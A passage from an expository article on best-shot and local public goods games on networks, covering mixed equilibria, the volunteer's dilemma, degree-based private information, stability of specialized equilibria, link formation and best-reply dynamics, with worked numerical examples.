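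|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.47 |

Players are more likely to go unserved when they have more neighbours. A player is willing to randomize only if the chance that none of their neighbours contributes equals c/v, so this chance must be the same at every degree. With more neighbours, each one therefore contributes less often. The player also contributes less often, so the chance of being unserved rises towards c/v.

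When every player has four neighbours, about 16 per cent of players contribute on average, which is below the 20 per cent minimum for any pure equilibrium on such a network. Some of the contributions are also wasted, since half of the contributors have a neighbour who contributes too.

Everyone's expected payoff is v − c, which is what a contributor gets in a pure equilibrium, so the players gain nothing from having neighbours. Any pure equilibrium would leave its free riders better off and its contributors no worse off.

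This is under-provision even if we accept that players can't coordinate. Suppose a planner could choose p but had to give everyone the same probability. The average payoff is v(1 − (1 − p)^(d+1)) − cp, which is highest when (1 − p)^d = c/((d + 1)v). The factor of d + 1 appears because a contribution can serve d + 1 people, but a selfish player counts only their own benefit. At degree 4, with c half of v, the best p is 0.44, compared with 0.16 in equilibrium. At the best p, 6 per cent of players would be unserved, and the average payoff would be 0.72v instead of 0.5v.

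When degrees differ, a mixed equilibrium can have some players randomizing while others do not. The valley of four towns, where c/v is 0.6, has three mixed equilibria. In the first, B and C each build with probability 0.4, and A and D never build. Each town's expected payoff is 4, so the total is 16, compared with 28 in any of the pure equilibria. A and D each have no library within reach 60 per cent of the time. In the second, D always builds, C never does, and A and B each build with probability 0.4. The third is the mirror image of the second.

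Equilibria like these are fragile. If A starts to build slightly more often than 0.4, B does better never to build. A should then always build, which leads to the pure equilibrium with libraries in A and D. *On the Structure and Stability of Boundary Mixed Steady States* (2026) similarly finds that in evolutionary games on networks, equilibria in which only some players randomize are unstable, except in degenerate cases. Mixed equilibria are therefore a more plausible description of people who face the problem once, without talking, than of neighbours who can watch each other and adjust.

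### Which games have no mixed equilibria

The best-shot game has mixed equilibria, such as those above, even though Bramoullé and Kranton write in a footnote to their survey, which also covers this game, that many of the games they study have none. The footnote is about games where players can contribute any amount and payoffs are concave, meaning that each additional unit is worth less than the one before. A player in such a game would rather give 3 units for certain than toss a coin between 2 and 4. In the best-shot game, players can't give an amount between 0 and 1 instead of randomizing, so the argument doesn't apply.

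Players may also randomize when they can give intermediate amounts, if only the largest contribution counts. Giving more then helps only if the player's contribution exceeds every neighbour's, which is more likely the more the player already gives. If every unit costs the same, giving either 0 or 1 is therefore at least as good as giving any amount in between. *Public Goods Games in Directed Networks* (2021) uses a similar argument to show that players randomize only between 0 and 1 when benefits flow one way.

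*Statistical Mechanics of maximal independent sets* confusingly uses "mixed equilibria" for outcomes of the Bramoullé–Kranton game in which some players give part of the full amount and nobody randomizes.

### The volunteer's dilemma

On a complete network, the best-shot game is the volunteer's dilemma, which the sociologist Andreas Diekmann introduced to model situations where one volunteer is enough for a whole group. With N players, everyone has N − 1 neighbours, so each player free rides with probability (c/v)^(1/(N−1)), and nobody volunteers with probability (c/v)^(N/(N−1)). If c is half of v, the probability that nobody volunteers is 25 per cent in a group of two and 42 per cent in a group of five.

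In a complete network, such as five people who are all neighbours, either everyone has the good or everyone goes without. In a large sparse network, usually only some people go without. Among 1,000 people with four neighbours each, about 420 go without on average, and it is very unlikely that everyone is served.

Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, connected the game with "diffusion of responsibility", the tendency of bystanders to leave an emergency for others to handle. The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had described this tendency in 1968. The formula implies that each person is less likely to volunteer in a larger group, and that larger groups are more likely to have no volunteer at all. According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), experiments support the first implication but usually not the second.

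A group also has pure equilibria with a single volunteer, but identical strangers have no way to settle on one of them. Diekmann (1993), in *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, points out that if a theory of rational play doesn't depend on players' names, its solution must be the mixed equilibrium, the only one in which all players use the same strategy. This argument is weaker on an irregular network, where players can tell their positions apart.

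It is also weaker when costs differ. Take the two neighbouring towns from the first section, which value a library at 10 and would pay 2 and 9 to build one. The low-cost town is willing to randomize only if the high-cost town builds with probability 0.8, and the high-cost town only if the low-cost town builds with probability 0.1. Neither builds with probability 0.18, and their combined expected payoff is 9, below the 11 they would get if the high-cost town always built alone.

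In Diekmann's example, three people watch someone drown, and only one of them can swim. In the mixed equilibrium, the swimmer is the least likely to jump in. Diekmann found this hard to believe, and in an experiment with pairs of students, the players with lower costs volunteered far more often.

Hillenbrand and Winter (2017), in *Volunteering under Population Uncertainty*, prove that a wider spread of possible group sizes with the same average never lowers the probability of volunteering in the symmetric equilibrium, and can raise it. In their model, a player is willing to randomize when the average of (1 − p)^(n−1) over the possible group sizes n equals c/v.

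Suppose c/v is 0.4. If a group is known to have three members, each volunteers with probability 0.37. If it is equally likely to have one, three or five members, the probability rises to 0.59, because the chance of being alone, with nobody else to volunteer, affects a player's decision more than the chance of having four companions. A player's risk of going without the good falls from 25 to 17 per cent.

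So not every kind of uncertainty reduces provision. But Hillenbrand and Winter compare mixed equilibria. An unknown group size also rules out the equilibria with one appointed volunteer, because that volunteer might not be there.

### Players who know only their own degree

Galeotti and colleagues study players who know how many neighbours they will have but not who those neighbours are. For example, someone deciding whether to get vaccinated before a busy year may know roughly how many people they will meet but not which ones. Players also know how common each degree (number of neighbours) is. In the basic version, the neighbours' degrees are independent of each other and of the player's own.

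Players can now base their decision only on their degree, and in a symmetric equilibrium everyone with the same degree follows the same strategy. Let q be the probability that a random neighbour contributes. A player with k neighbours has no contributing neighbour with probability (1 − q)^k. Contributing yields v − c and free riding has an expected payoff of v(1 − (1 − q)^k), so contributing is a best reply when

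(1 − q)^k ≥ c/v.

The left side falls as k rises, so there is a threshold. Players with fewer neighbours than the threshold contribute, those with more free ride, and those exactly at it may randomize. There is only one such equilibrium. If players used a higher threshold, q would be higher too, which would make contributing less attractive to everyone and push the threshold back down. (Charness, Feri and colleagues found considerable support for the model in *Experimental Games on Networks* (2013).)

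To find q, we need the degrees of neighbours, who have more links on average than players in general. Suppose 50 players have one link each and 50 have four. Of the 250 link ends, 200 belong to players with four links, so a neighbour reached by following a random link has degree 4 with probability 0.8, although only half of all players do. In general, if a share P(k) of players have degree k, a random neighbour has degree k with probability kP(k) divided by the average degree.

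Let c/v be 0.6 and suppose that only the degree-1 players contribute. Then q is 0.2. A degree-1 player has no contributing neighbour with probability 0.8, above 0.6, so contributing is a best reply. For a degree-4 player the probability is 0.8^4, or about 0.41, below 0.6, so free riding is a best reply. This is the equilibrium, and it leaves about 41 per cent of the degree-4 players, or 20 per cent of all players, unserved.

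The weighting by degree matters. Players who assumed that half of their neighbours had degree 1 would put q at 0.5 if all degree-1 players contributed. Even a player with one neighbour would then prefer to free ride, since the chance that the neighbour does not contribute, 0.5, is below 0.6.

Players with more links always do at least as well here as those with fewer, which is not always true in a pure equilibrium. With v = 1, degree-1 players get 0.4 and degree-4 players expect 0.59, even though degree-4 players are much more likely to go without the good.

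### Too few contributors, and the wrong ones

The good is under-provided in this example. If a degree-4 player does not contribute, that player is unserved with probability 0.41. Each of the four neighbours is also unserved with probability 0.41, because a neighbour has degree 4 with probability 0.8 and has no other contributing neighbour with probability 0.8^3. By contributing at a cost of 0.6, the player would serve, on average, about two people who would otherwise go without. This would raise the expected total payoff by 1.45 but lower the player's own expected payoff by 0.19.

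The contributors are also badly placed. If the degree-4 players contributed and the degree-1 players didn't, there would be just as many contributors, but only 10 per cent of all players would be unserved and the average payoff would be 0.6 instead of 0.5. In the equilibrium, a fifth of the degree-1 players are linked to another degree-1 player. Both players in each of these pairs contribute, so one of their contributions is wasted.

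On a star, one contribution from the hub is enough to serve everyone. But Galeotti and colleagues note that the hub does not contribute in their equilibrium with private information, so the leaves have to, which takes more contributions in total. The players whose contributions would do the most good also have the most reason to expect that somebody else will contribute.

### Denser networks

Adding links has two opposing effects on contributions. Neighbours with higher degrees are less likely to contribute, which gives a player of a given degree more reason to contribute. Galeotti and colleagues prove that when neighbours' degrees rise, the threshold never falls, but a random neighbour of a player at the new threshold is no more likely to contribute than before.

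In the example, c/v is 25/64, or about 0.39. At first, a random neighbour is equally likely to have degree 1 or 2. The degree-1 players contribute and the degree-2 players free ride, so q is 1/2. The network then becomes denser, so that a random neighbour is equally likely to have degree 2 or 3. The degree-2 players now contribute with probability 3/4 and the degree-3 players free ride, so q is 3/8. The degree-2 players are willing to randomize because the probability that neither of their neighbours contributes is (5/8)^2 = 25/64, which equals c/v.

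Converting these figures into shares of the population shows the overall effect.

| | Neighbours of degree 1 or 2 | Neighbours of degree 2 or 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Players who contribute | 67% | 45% |
| Players who are unserved | 8% | 16% |
| Average payoff (v = 1) | 0.656 | 0.668 |

In the denser network, the share of players who go without the good almost doubles, but the average payoff rises slightly because fewer players provide it. The payoff of a player whose degree stays at 2 falls from 0.75 to 0.61.

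More links in the population don't always mean better-connected neighbours. Suppose half of the players have degree 2 and half have degree 10, and the first group then gains links until its members have degree 8. Nobody's degree has fallen, but the chance that a random neighbour has degree 10 drops from 5/6 to 5/9, because the first group now holds a larger share of the link ends. Galeotti and colleagues use this case to explain why their result refers to the degrees of neighbours rather than of players in general.

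### How much depends on independence

The formula (1 − q)^k also appears in the mean-field estimate for large networks, where it is inaccurate because neighbours respond to each other's actions. Cimini (2014), in *Evolutionary network games*, notes that the mean-field assumption resembles a setting in which players know only how many neighbours they have, though the analogy isn't perfect. With private information, each player's action depends only on their own degree, so the formula is exact as long as neighbours' degrees are independent.

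That assumption is false in many real networks. Galeotti and colleagues cite evidence that well-connected people tend to be linked to each other in networks of scientific co-authors and film actors, while well-connected nodes in the physical internet tend to be linked to poorly connected ones. The next table uses the earlier example, with degrees 1 and 4 and c/v at 0.6, and changes only who is linked to whom.

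| Links | Degree-1 players contribute | Degree-4 players contribute | All players unserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree-1 players link only to degree-4 players | always | never | 16% |
| Independent of degree | always | never | 20% |
| Players link only to others of the same degree | 40% of the time | 12% of the time | 44% |

In the last row, each group forms its own regular network and plays the mixed equilibrium described earlier. There is no longer a threshold, but players with more neighbours still contribute less. More than twice as many people lack the good as under independence, so the example with 41 per cent of degree-4 players unserved is far from the worst case.

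Correlation between neighbours' degrees can also bring back the multiple equilibria that private information was supposed to remove. When better-connected players have less-connected neighbours, Galeotti and colleagues prove that there is only one equilibrium in which contributions never rise with degree, but there may be others in which they do. Suppose everyone knows that the population consists entirely of separate stars with four leaves each, so players at the leaves know that their neighbour is a hub. It is an equilibrium for all the leaves to contribute and all the hubs to free ride, but it is also an equilibrium for only the hubs to contribute. The claim that the hub of a star free rides therefore depends on considering only equilibria in which contributions never rise with degree, or on the players not knowing that they are on a star.

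In *Dynamics to equilibrium in Network Games*, Cimini, Castellano and Sánchez (2014) compared the threshold prediction with simulations in which players could see what their neighbours did. They used random networks of 10,000 players, set c to half of v, and let players switch to best replies until they reached a pure equilibrium. The share of players who contributed did fall with degree, but gradually instead of dropping at a threshold. The predicted number of contributors was compatible with the simulations only when the average degree was low.

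They also tried to steer the simulations towards the predicted pattern by making everyone below the threshold contribute and everyone above it free ride, while letting players exactly at the threshold adjust. This never produced a pure equilibrium. That is expected, because the threshold pattern leaves some free riders without a contributing neighbour and some contributors next to each other, and these players would want to change if they could see their neighbours' choices. The result shows that a player's degree is a rough guide to behaviour once neighbours can observe each other, and that the under-provision in the model comes from players' lack of information.

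Knowing a little more can help players considerably. Galeotti and colleagues also consider players who know their neighbours' degrees. They prove that at least one equilibrium is still regular, with players contributing less if they have more neighbours or if those neighbours have fewer links, but others can be irregular.

In one such equilibrium of the example with degrees 1 and 4 and independent links, a degree-1 player with a degree-4 neighbour always contributes, so a degree-4 player with at least one degree-1 neighbour can free ride. The remaining degree-4 players, whose neighbours all have degree 4, contribute about 23 per cent of the time. Two degree-1 players linked to each other each contribute 40 per cent of the time. The share of players unserved falls from 20 to 13 per cent, and the average payoff rises from 0.50 to 0.58.

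The two linked degree-1 players know everything about their own small network, yet both go without the good 36 per cent of the time. They are in identical positions, so they cannot use what they know about degrees to work out which of them should contribute.

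## Contributions of any size, and the effect of a new link

In Bramoullé and Kranton's 2007 model, players can contribute any amount instead of all or nothing, and each benefits from the sum of their own and their neighbours' contributions. A farmer testing a new seed, for example, can plant one row or a whole field, and can learn as much from a neighbour's trial as from their own.

Player i chooses an effort eᵢ of zero or more and gets

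b(eᵢ + total effort of i's neighbours) − c·eᵢ.

Here c is the cost of one unit of effort, not of the whole good. The benefit b rises with effort, but each additional unit adds less than the one before. A player with no neighbours stops at the effort e* where the benefit of one more unit equals its cost, so b′(e*) = c. For a player with neighbours, the best reply is to make up the difference if the neighbours' total effort is below e*, and to contribute nothing otherwise.

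The numerical examples below use b(x) = 2√x and c = 1. Then b′(x) = 1/√x, so e* is 1.

### Specialized, distributed and hybrid equilibria

In a specialized equilibrium, every player gives either e* or nothing, and those who give e* are specialists. In a distributed equilibrium, everyone gives something but less than e*. Any other equilibrium is a hybrid. A set of lecture notes on the model, *Play on networks 1* (2005), gives an example of each for four players who are all neighbours:

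- Specialized: one player gives 1 and the others give nothing.
- Distributed: each player gives 1/4.
- Hybrid: one player gives 1/4, another gives 3/4, and the other two give nothing.

On this network, any division of one unit among the four players is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many equilibria. A star with two or more leaves has only specialized equilibria. For example, if the hub of a star with three leaves gave 0.4, each leaf would add 0.6. The hub would then have access to 2.2 units and would do better to give nothing.

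The specialists in a specialized equilibrium form a maximal independent set, for the same reasons as in the best-shot game. Unlike in that game, a free rider with only one specialist neighbour would make up the shortfall if that neighbour gave slightly less, because the free rider has access to exactly e*. This small difference matters for stability.

In *Constrained public goods in networks*, Allouch and King (2019) let each player give at most 1 unit, while each wants a total of k units from themselves and their neighbours. If k is a whole number, there is always an equilibrium in which everyone gives 1 or 0. In such an equilibrium, each contributor has at most k − 1 contributing neighbours, and each free rider has at least k. With k = 2, this is the public goods game from the second section in which a player contributes if at most one neighbour does. Among four players who are all neighbours,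 any two can then be the contributors. With k = 2.5, these four players have no such equilibrium, because somebody has to supply the last half unit.

### Why every equilibrium provides too little

A small increase in player j's effort benefits j and all of j's neighbours. In an efficient outcome, the combined benefit to all of them from one more unit equals its cost:

b′(effort within j's reach) + the sum of b′(effort within k's reach) over j's neighbours k = c.

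In equilibrium, a contributor's own marginal benefit equals c. Adding the neighbours' marginal benefits brings the sum above c, so more effort would raise the total payoff. Every contributor with at least one neighbour therefore gives too little, and no equilibrium is efficient on a network with a link. *Local public good provisioning in networks* (2012) starts from this inefficiency and looks for a mechanism to correct it.

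For two neighbours, total effort in equilibrium is 1. Their combined payoff from total effort X is 4√X − X, which is 3 in equilibrium and reaches its maximum of 4 at X = 4.

The equilibrium isn't even Pareto efficient, unlike the pure equilibria of the best-shot game. If one neighbour gives 1 and the other gives nothing, their payoffs are 1 and 2. If they gave 2.5 and 1.5 instead, their payoffs would be 1.5 and 2.5. But either would then want to give nothing, because the other would be giving more than 1.

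The gap between the efficient and equilibrium contributions grows with the number of people who share a contribution. If a hub's effort h is the only contribution in a star of n players, the efficient amount satisfies n/√h = 1, so h = n². In a star of four players, the efficient amount is 16 units, while a hub that contributes in equilibrium gives 1.

Equilibria also differ in how much total payoff they lose. A ring of four players has a distributed equilibrium, in which each player gives 1/3, and a specialized one, in which two players on opposite sides each give 1 and the others give nothing. The specialized equilibrium takes more effort (2 units against 4/3), but its total payoff is higher (7.66 against 6.67) because each free rider benefits from 2 units. If effort beyond 1 were worth nothing, the specialized equilibrium would have the lower total payoff, 6 against 6.67.

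### Which equilibria are stable

Bramoullé and Kranton test which of the many equilibria survive a small disturbance. They change everyone's effort slightly and then let all players switch to best replies, round after round. An equilibrium is stable if play returns to it after every sufficiently small change. They prove that an equilibrium is stable only if it is specialized and each free rider has at least two specialist neighbours.

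Such a free rider's neighbours contribute at least 2e* in total, so the free rider still contributes nothing if a specialist cuts effort slightly. The specialists' neighbours therefore don't change their effort, and the specialists return to e*.

On a star with three leaves, the equilibrium in which the leaves contribute passes this test, since the hub has three specialist neighbours. The equilibrium in which the hub contributes fails. Suppose the hub's effort slips from 1 to 0.99, and the leaves and the hub then respond in turn. Each leaf adds 0.01, so the hub receives 0.03 and cuts its effort to 0.97. The leaves respond with 0.03 each, and the hub cuts to 0.91, then 0.73, 0.19 and finally 0. By then the leaves give 1 each. (If everyone responds at once, the shortfall grows in the same way, but play ends up alternating between everyone giving 1 and everyone giving 0.)

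The stable equilibrium has the lower total payoff here, 6.46 against 7. With this benefit function, the same is true on every star with two or more leaves.

Many networks have no stable equilibrium by this test. When all players are neighbours, a specialized equilibrium has only one specialist, so no free rider can have two specialist neighbours. The valley of four towns has no stable equilibrium either. If A and C contribute, D relies on C alone. If A and D contribute, B and C each rely on one neighbour. If B and D contribute, A relies on B alone.

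### Stable sets of equilibria

Bervoets and Faure (2018), in *Stability in Games with Continua of Equilibria*, reply that the test is too strict when equilibria lie next to each other. Two neighbours are in equilibrium whenever their efforts add up to 1. After a small disturbance they may settle on a slightly different split, so no single split is stable. But they return to some split that adds up to 1, so the set of all such splits can be stable.

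In the valley, every equilibrium belongs to one connected set. Listing the towns' efforts in order, the equilibria are

(1, 0, α, 1 − α) and (α, 1 − α, 0, 1), for any α between 0 and 1.

The first family runs from the equilibrium where A and D contribute (α = 0) to the one where A and C do (α = 1). The second runs from the equilibrium where B and D contribute to the one where A and D do. After a disturbance, the towns return to this set and to a total effort of 2, though they may divide that effort differently.

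Bervoets and Faure study players who move gradually towards their best replies. They prove that a connected set of equilibria is stable if and only if it includes a specialized equilibrium and, in every specialized equilibrium it includes, each specialist and the free riders who rely on that specialist alone are all linked to one another. The hub equilibrium on a star still fails, because the leaves rely on the hub alone and aren't linked to each other.

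Every network has at least one stable set, because any connected set that includes a maximum independent set of specialists is stable. The reason is that two free riders who rely only on the same specialist must be neighbours. If they were not, replacing the specialist with both of them would give an independent set larger than the maximum.

Their "kite" example shows how the two tests differ. Three players, H, P and Q, are all linked to one another, and H is also linked to T, who has no other links. In equilibrium, either H alone gives 1, or T gives 1 and P and Q split another unit between them. No equilibrium passes Bramoullé and Kranton's test. Under the newer test, the set of equilibria in which P and Q split a unit is stable, but the equilibrium in which only H gives is not.

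Bervoets and Faure found that at least 99.5 per cent of the 11,716,571 different connected networks of ten players have a continuum of equilibria. About 68 per cent of the networks have exactly one stable set, and none has more than six. So connected sets narrow the prediction a good deal, though often not to a single pattern of contributions.

The proofs use a quantity that rises as players adjust. With e* equal to 1, it is

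P = Σeᵢ − ½Σeᵢ² − Σeᵢeⱼ,

where the last sum runs over linked pairs. In equilibrium P works out as half of the total effort, which helps to explain why adjustment tends to lead away from equilibria with few contributors. On the star, P is 1/2 when the hub contributes and 3/2 when the three leaves do.

More effort doesn't always mean higher payoffs, and players with the same best replies can have very different payoffs. In *The Importance of Network Topology in Local Contribution Games*, Corbo, Calvó-Armengol and Parkes (2007) found that when contributions are strong substitutes, hub-like networks have both the best and the worst equilibria. With their payoff function, a specialist gets 1/2 in a specialized equilibrium and a free rider gets 0, so the best equilibrium on a star is the one where the leaves contribute. In the example above, that equilibrium is the worse of the two.

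Specialization also depends on how well a neighbour's effort replaces one's own. In their later survey, Bramoullé and Kranton consider two groups of three, with every player linked to everyone in the other group. Each unit of a neighbour's effort counts as δ units of one's own. If δ is below 1/3, the only equilibrium is for everyone to give 1/(1 + 3δ). If δ is above 1/3, there are two more equilibria, in which each member of one group gives 1 and the other group free rides.

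### When only the largest contribution counts

Unlike in Bramoullé and Kranton's model, contributions in the best-shot game are all or nothing, and extra ones are worthless. Ghosh and Kundu (2019) keep only the second difference in *Best-shot network games with continuous action space*, where players can give any amount but each benefits only from the largest contribution within reach.

A player now gains nothing by topping up a neighbour's effort. If the largest contribution among the neighbours is 0.6, a player who adds 0.4 still has only 0.6. The player must either accept 0.6 or provide a full unit. With the benefit function above, providing the unit gives a payoff of 2 − 1 = 1, and relying on a neighbour's effort m gives 2√m. The player therefore free rides if m is above 1/4 and contributes a full unit if it is below.

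Every equilibrium is therefore specialized, and the specialists again form a maximal independent set. Every equilibrium is also stable. If the hub of a star lowers its effort from 1 to 0.9, the leaves still get 1.90 by free riding, so they contribute nothing and the hub returns to 1. In this example, play returns to equilibrium in one round if each player's effort changes by less than 1/4.

The hub equilibrium in Bramoullé and Kranton's model is therefore unstable because contributions add up, not because players can choose how much to give. In Ghosh and Kundu's model, small disturbances can't help select between equilibria, although larger mistakes may do so in the binary game.

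The good is still under-provided on any network with at least one link, because specialists ignore how much their neighbours would gain from a larger contribution. As in the best-shot game, the best equilibrium is the one with the fewest specialists.

Ghosh and Kundu also vary how far the benefits travel. If benefits reach people up to L links away, specialists must be more than L links apart, and everyone else must be within L links of a specialist. With L = 2, the valley has three equilibria: B alone, C alone, or A and D together. If instead a neighbour's effort provides only a fraction of its full benefit, the equilibria in the numerical example stay the same until that fraction falls to 1/4, below which everyone contributes.

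### Adding a link

A new link gives two players access to each other's contributions, but it may lead one of them to stop contributing. Bramoullé and Kranton conclude that the total payoff can be higher when a network has "holes".

In the best equilibrium for two separate stars with four leaves each, both hubs contribute 1, everyone has 1 unit within reach, and the total payoff is 18. Linking the hubs produces the double star from the discussion of misallocation. In the best equilibrium there, one hub and the other hub's four leaves contribute.

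| Payoff of | Before the link | After the link |
|---|---|---|
| The hub that still contributes | 1 | 1 |
| Each of its leaves | 2 | 2 |
| The hub that stops | 1 | 4.47 |
| Each of its leaves | 2 | 1 |
| All ten players | 18 | 17.47 |

The hub that stops gains 3.47, because it saves its own effort and has 5 units within reach. Its leaves lose 4 between them. For stars with three leaves each, *Play on networks 1* gives the general condition: the total falls if the cost of two extra contributions, 2ce*, is more than the value of the extra effort within reach to the hub that stops, b(4e*) − b(e*). With b(x) = 2√x and c = 1, both are 2 and the total stays the same.

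Such a loss can occur only if both newly linked players were contributing. If at least one of them was free riding, everyone's old action is still a best reply, so the best equilibrium is at least as good as before.

The example assumes that players reach the best equilibrium both before and after the link is added. This is doubtful in Bramoullé and Kranton's model because the equilibrium in which the hubs contribute is unstable. In the stable equilibrium, all eight leaves contribute. If players are already in that equilibrium, adding the link leaves their contributions and the total payoff of 16 unchanged.

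Ghosh and Kundu's model supports the warning more strongly, because the hub equilibria are stable there. The loss is also larger, with the total falling from 18 to 15, because the hub that stops contributing gets nothing extra from having several contributing neighbours.

Linking two contributors can also help. On a ring of four where players 1 and 3 contribute, a link between them lets player 1's contribution serve everyone, so player 3 can stop contributing. In Ghosh and Kundu's model, this raises the total payoff from 6 to 7.

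A similar trade-off appears in a model where players experiment over time and learn from their own and their neighbours' successes. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2024), in *Experimentation in Networks*, found that players experiment less in denser networks, so total information falls. Players' welfare first rises with density and then falls, peaking where discovery and the spread of discoveries are in balance.

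Encouraging a free rider to contribute can reduce total effort too. Bervoets and Makihara show how this can happen when players are otherwise identical in *Public Goods in Networks: Comparative Statics Results*. Suppose a star has three leaves and a neighbour's effort counts for half as much as one's own. The leaves give 1 each, and the hub gives nothing because the leaves already provide it with the equivalent of 1.5 units. If a subsidy raises the hub's target from 1 to 1.6, the hub gives 0.4 and each leaf cuts its effort to 0.8, so total effort falls from 3 to 2.8.

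### When players choose their own links

So far the network has been fixed, but people often choose whom to learn from. In *The law of the few*, Galeotti and Goyal (2010) let players acquire information themselves and pay to form links to access what others have acquired. The title refers to the finding that most people get most of their information from a very small group, whose members otherwise look much like everyone else.

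In every strict equilibrium of their model, a few linked players acquire all the information, and the rest acquire none and link to them. An equilibrium is strict if any player who changed anything would be worse off. This pattern arises even though all players are identical.

The cost of links limits the size of this core. Suppose a link costs 0.3. A link to someone who gives e saves a player e units of effort, so at c = 1 it is worth forming only if e is more than 0.3. Total effort in the core is e* = 1, so the core has at most three members, however large the population is. With three members, each could give 1/3, and everyone else would incur a cost of 0.9 for three links instead of 1 for their own effort.

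Letting players choose their links also changes the prediction for a star. On a fixed star, the leaves contribute in the stable equilibrium of Bramoullé and Kranton's model. If the leaves could form links, one contributing leaf would pay 0.3 for a link to another and save its own effort of 1. That equilibrium therefore disappears, but the one in which the hub contributes survives.

Under-provision can be severe because total effort stays at e* no matter how many people benefit from it. If nine players link to a single provider, the efficient contribution is 100 units by the formula above, but the provider contributes only 1.

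Kinateder and Merlino (2022) relax the assumption that everyone is alike. They point out that a farmer with a bigger plot values the same information more, which affects both how much people provide and whom they link to. In their model, players can also choose how strong to make each link. The network still has a core and a periphery, with every member of the periphery linked to the whole core.

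*Connectors and Influencers* reports that laboratory subjects also tend to form a star when they can buy information and choose links. In small groups, the subject at the hub bought about the equilibrium amount of information. In large groups, the hub bought more and earned little as a result, at least when subjects saw only their own payoffs.

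## How play settles, and which equilibria survive mistakes

Players soon reach an equilibrium if they revise their actions one at a time, but may never reach one if they all revise at once. After they reach an equilibrium, an occasional mistake can move them to another, and over a very long time such mistakes favour some equilibria over others.

### Revising one at a time

Suppose the four towns of the valley pay for their libraries year by year, and at first all four have one. A closes its library because B has one, then B closes its library because C has one, and C closes its library because D has one. A now has no library within reach, so it reopens its own. After four moves play has settled, with libraries in A and D.

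Play always settles when players take turns. A player starts contributing only if no neighbour contributes. The player would then stop only if a neighbour started, but no neighbour has a reason to start while the player contributes, so a player who starts never stops again. Each player can at most stop once and later start once, so n players make at most 2n moves in total.

The order of moves can greatly affect how long play takes to settle and which equilibrium it reaches. Suppose everyone on a star with 11 leaves contributes. If the hub revises first, it stops, and play settles after that one move with all the leaves contributing. If ten leaves stop first, the hub then stops because the eleventh leaf still contributes, and the ten leaves start contributing again. This takes 21 moves and leads to the same equilibrium. If all 11 leaves stop before the hub revises, the hub is the only contributor.

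Komarovsky and colleagues also found that best replies settle in a number of steps proportional to the number of players. Computer scientists knew the same procedure as a self-stabilizing algorithm, one that reaches a valid outcome from any starting point. *Minimizing Intellectual Property Risks via Self-Stabilizing Algorithms* (2026) credits Shukla, Rosenkrantz and Ravi with the initial work on such algorithms for maximal independent sets.

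The argument depends on players using best replies. Cimini also studied players who copy a randomly chosen neighbour if that neighbour earned more. Free riders earn more than the neighbours they rely on, so contributors copy free riders and never the reverse. Unless everyone contributes at the start, contributions die out, and the players are stuck in a profile that isn't an equilibrium.

### A potential function

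A potential function assigns a number to each action profile, and the number rises whenever a player makes a profitable change. For the best-shot game, one such function is

P = (number of contributors) − 2 × (number of links between contributors).

A player who starts because no neighbour contributes adds one contributor and no links between contributors, so P rises by 1. A player who stops because m neighbours contribute removes one contributor and m of these links, so P rises by 2m − 1, which is at least 1. In the valley, the towns' four moves raise P from −2 to −1, 0, 1 and then 2.

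In equilibrium, P equals the number of contributors, because no two contributors are neighbours. P must be highest at an equilibrium, because anywhere else some player could raise it. The equilibria with the most contributors therefore have the highest P, and when costs are equal they have the lowest total payoff of any equilibrium. But best replies need not lead to these equilibria. On the star, play can stop with either the leaves contributing (P = 11) or the hub contributing (P = 1), because in both cases no single player gains by changing.

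Klimm and Stahlberg (2023), in *Complexity of equilibria in binary public goods games on undirected graphs*, obtain a potential by turning the game into a congestion game, in which players choose resources that cost more when others use them too. A contributor uses all of their links, and each link costs 1 if the player at the other end also uses it. A non-contributor has a fixed cost of ½. Contributing costs 0 if no neighbour contributes and at least 1 otherwise, so players prefer to contribute exactly when no neighbour does. The potential of this congestion game equals P up to sign, scale and a constant.

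Their construction also covers games where a player contributes if fewer than k neighbours do, and k can differ between players. Best replies then settle within a number of steps proportional to n². If some links count for more than others, finding an equilibrium becomes as hard as a large class of search problems with no known fast general method. This difficulty doesn't arise in the best-shot game, because one contributing neighbour is enough however strong the link is.

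P is an ordinal potential, meaning it rises when a player gains by switching and falls when a player loses by switching, but it doesn't measure how much the player gains. A player who stops contributing always saves c, but P rises by 1 if one neighbour contributes and by 5 if three do.

Most networks have no exact potential, one that changes by the same amount as the payoff of the player who moves. Suppose three towns P, Q and R lie in a row, with the valley's value of 10 and cost of 6, and R has a library throughout. Let P and Q make four changes, some of them unprofitable:

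- P opens a library and gains 4.
- Q opens one and loses 6.
- P closes its library and gains 6.
- Q closes its library and gains 6, because it can still use R's.

The towns are back where they started, so if the game had an exact potential, the payoff changes would add up to zero. They add up to 10, so it has none. The same is true on any network where some player has two neighbours who are not linked to each other. A complete network does have an exact potential, equal to v if anyone contributes, minus c for each contributor.

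### When everyone revises at once

Suppose nobody contributes, everyone has at least one neighbour, and all players revise at the same moment. Each sees no contributing neighbour and starts contributing. In the next period, each sees every neighbour contributing, so they all stop. The players alternate forever between all contributing and none contributing. P doesn't prevent this, because it rises only when one player changes while the others keep their choices fixed.

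Random delays break the cycle. In *Stochastic Stability in the Best Shot Game*, Boncinelli and Pin (2010) let each player revise independently with probability β in each period. From any profile that isn't an equilibrium, there is some chance that players change one at a time and reach an equilibrium within 2n periods. This chance recurs, so play eventually settles with probability 1.

Two neighbours who both start at 0 settle as soon as exactly one of them revises, which has probability 2β(1 − β) in each period. If β is ½, the chance that they are still unsettled after ten periods is about 0.1 per cent. If β is 0.9, it is about 14 per cent, because they usually both revise in the same period.

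Giakkoupis and Ziccardi (2023), in *Distributed Self-Stabilizing MIS with Few States and Weak Communication*, analysed how long this takes when β is ½. On a complete network where everyone starts by contributing, about half of the contributors stop in each period, so 1,000 players need about ten periods to get down to one or two. If the last few all stop together, everyone has to try again. The expected time grows with the logarithm of n on complete networks and on trees. On any network where nobody has more than D neighbours, it grows no faster than D times this logarithm.

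Giakkoupis and Ziccardi conjectured that the settling time grows no faster than some power of log n on every network. Brinker, Emek and Louidor (2026) refuted this in *Self-Stabilizing Algorithms in the Uniform Port Model*, so play can settle more slowly on some networks. They also designed a different procedure that settles in time proportional to (log n)² on every network, but its participants do more than follow the best-shot rule with random delays.

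### Two fair rounds

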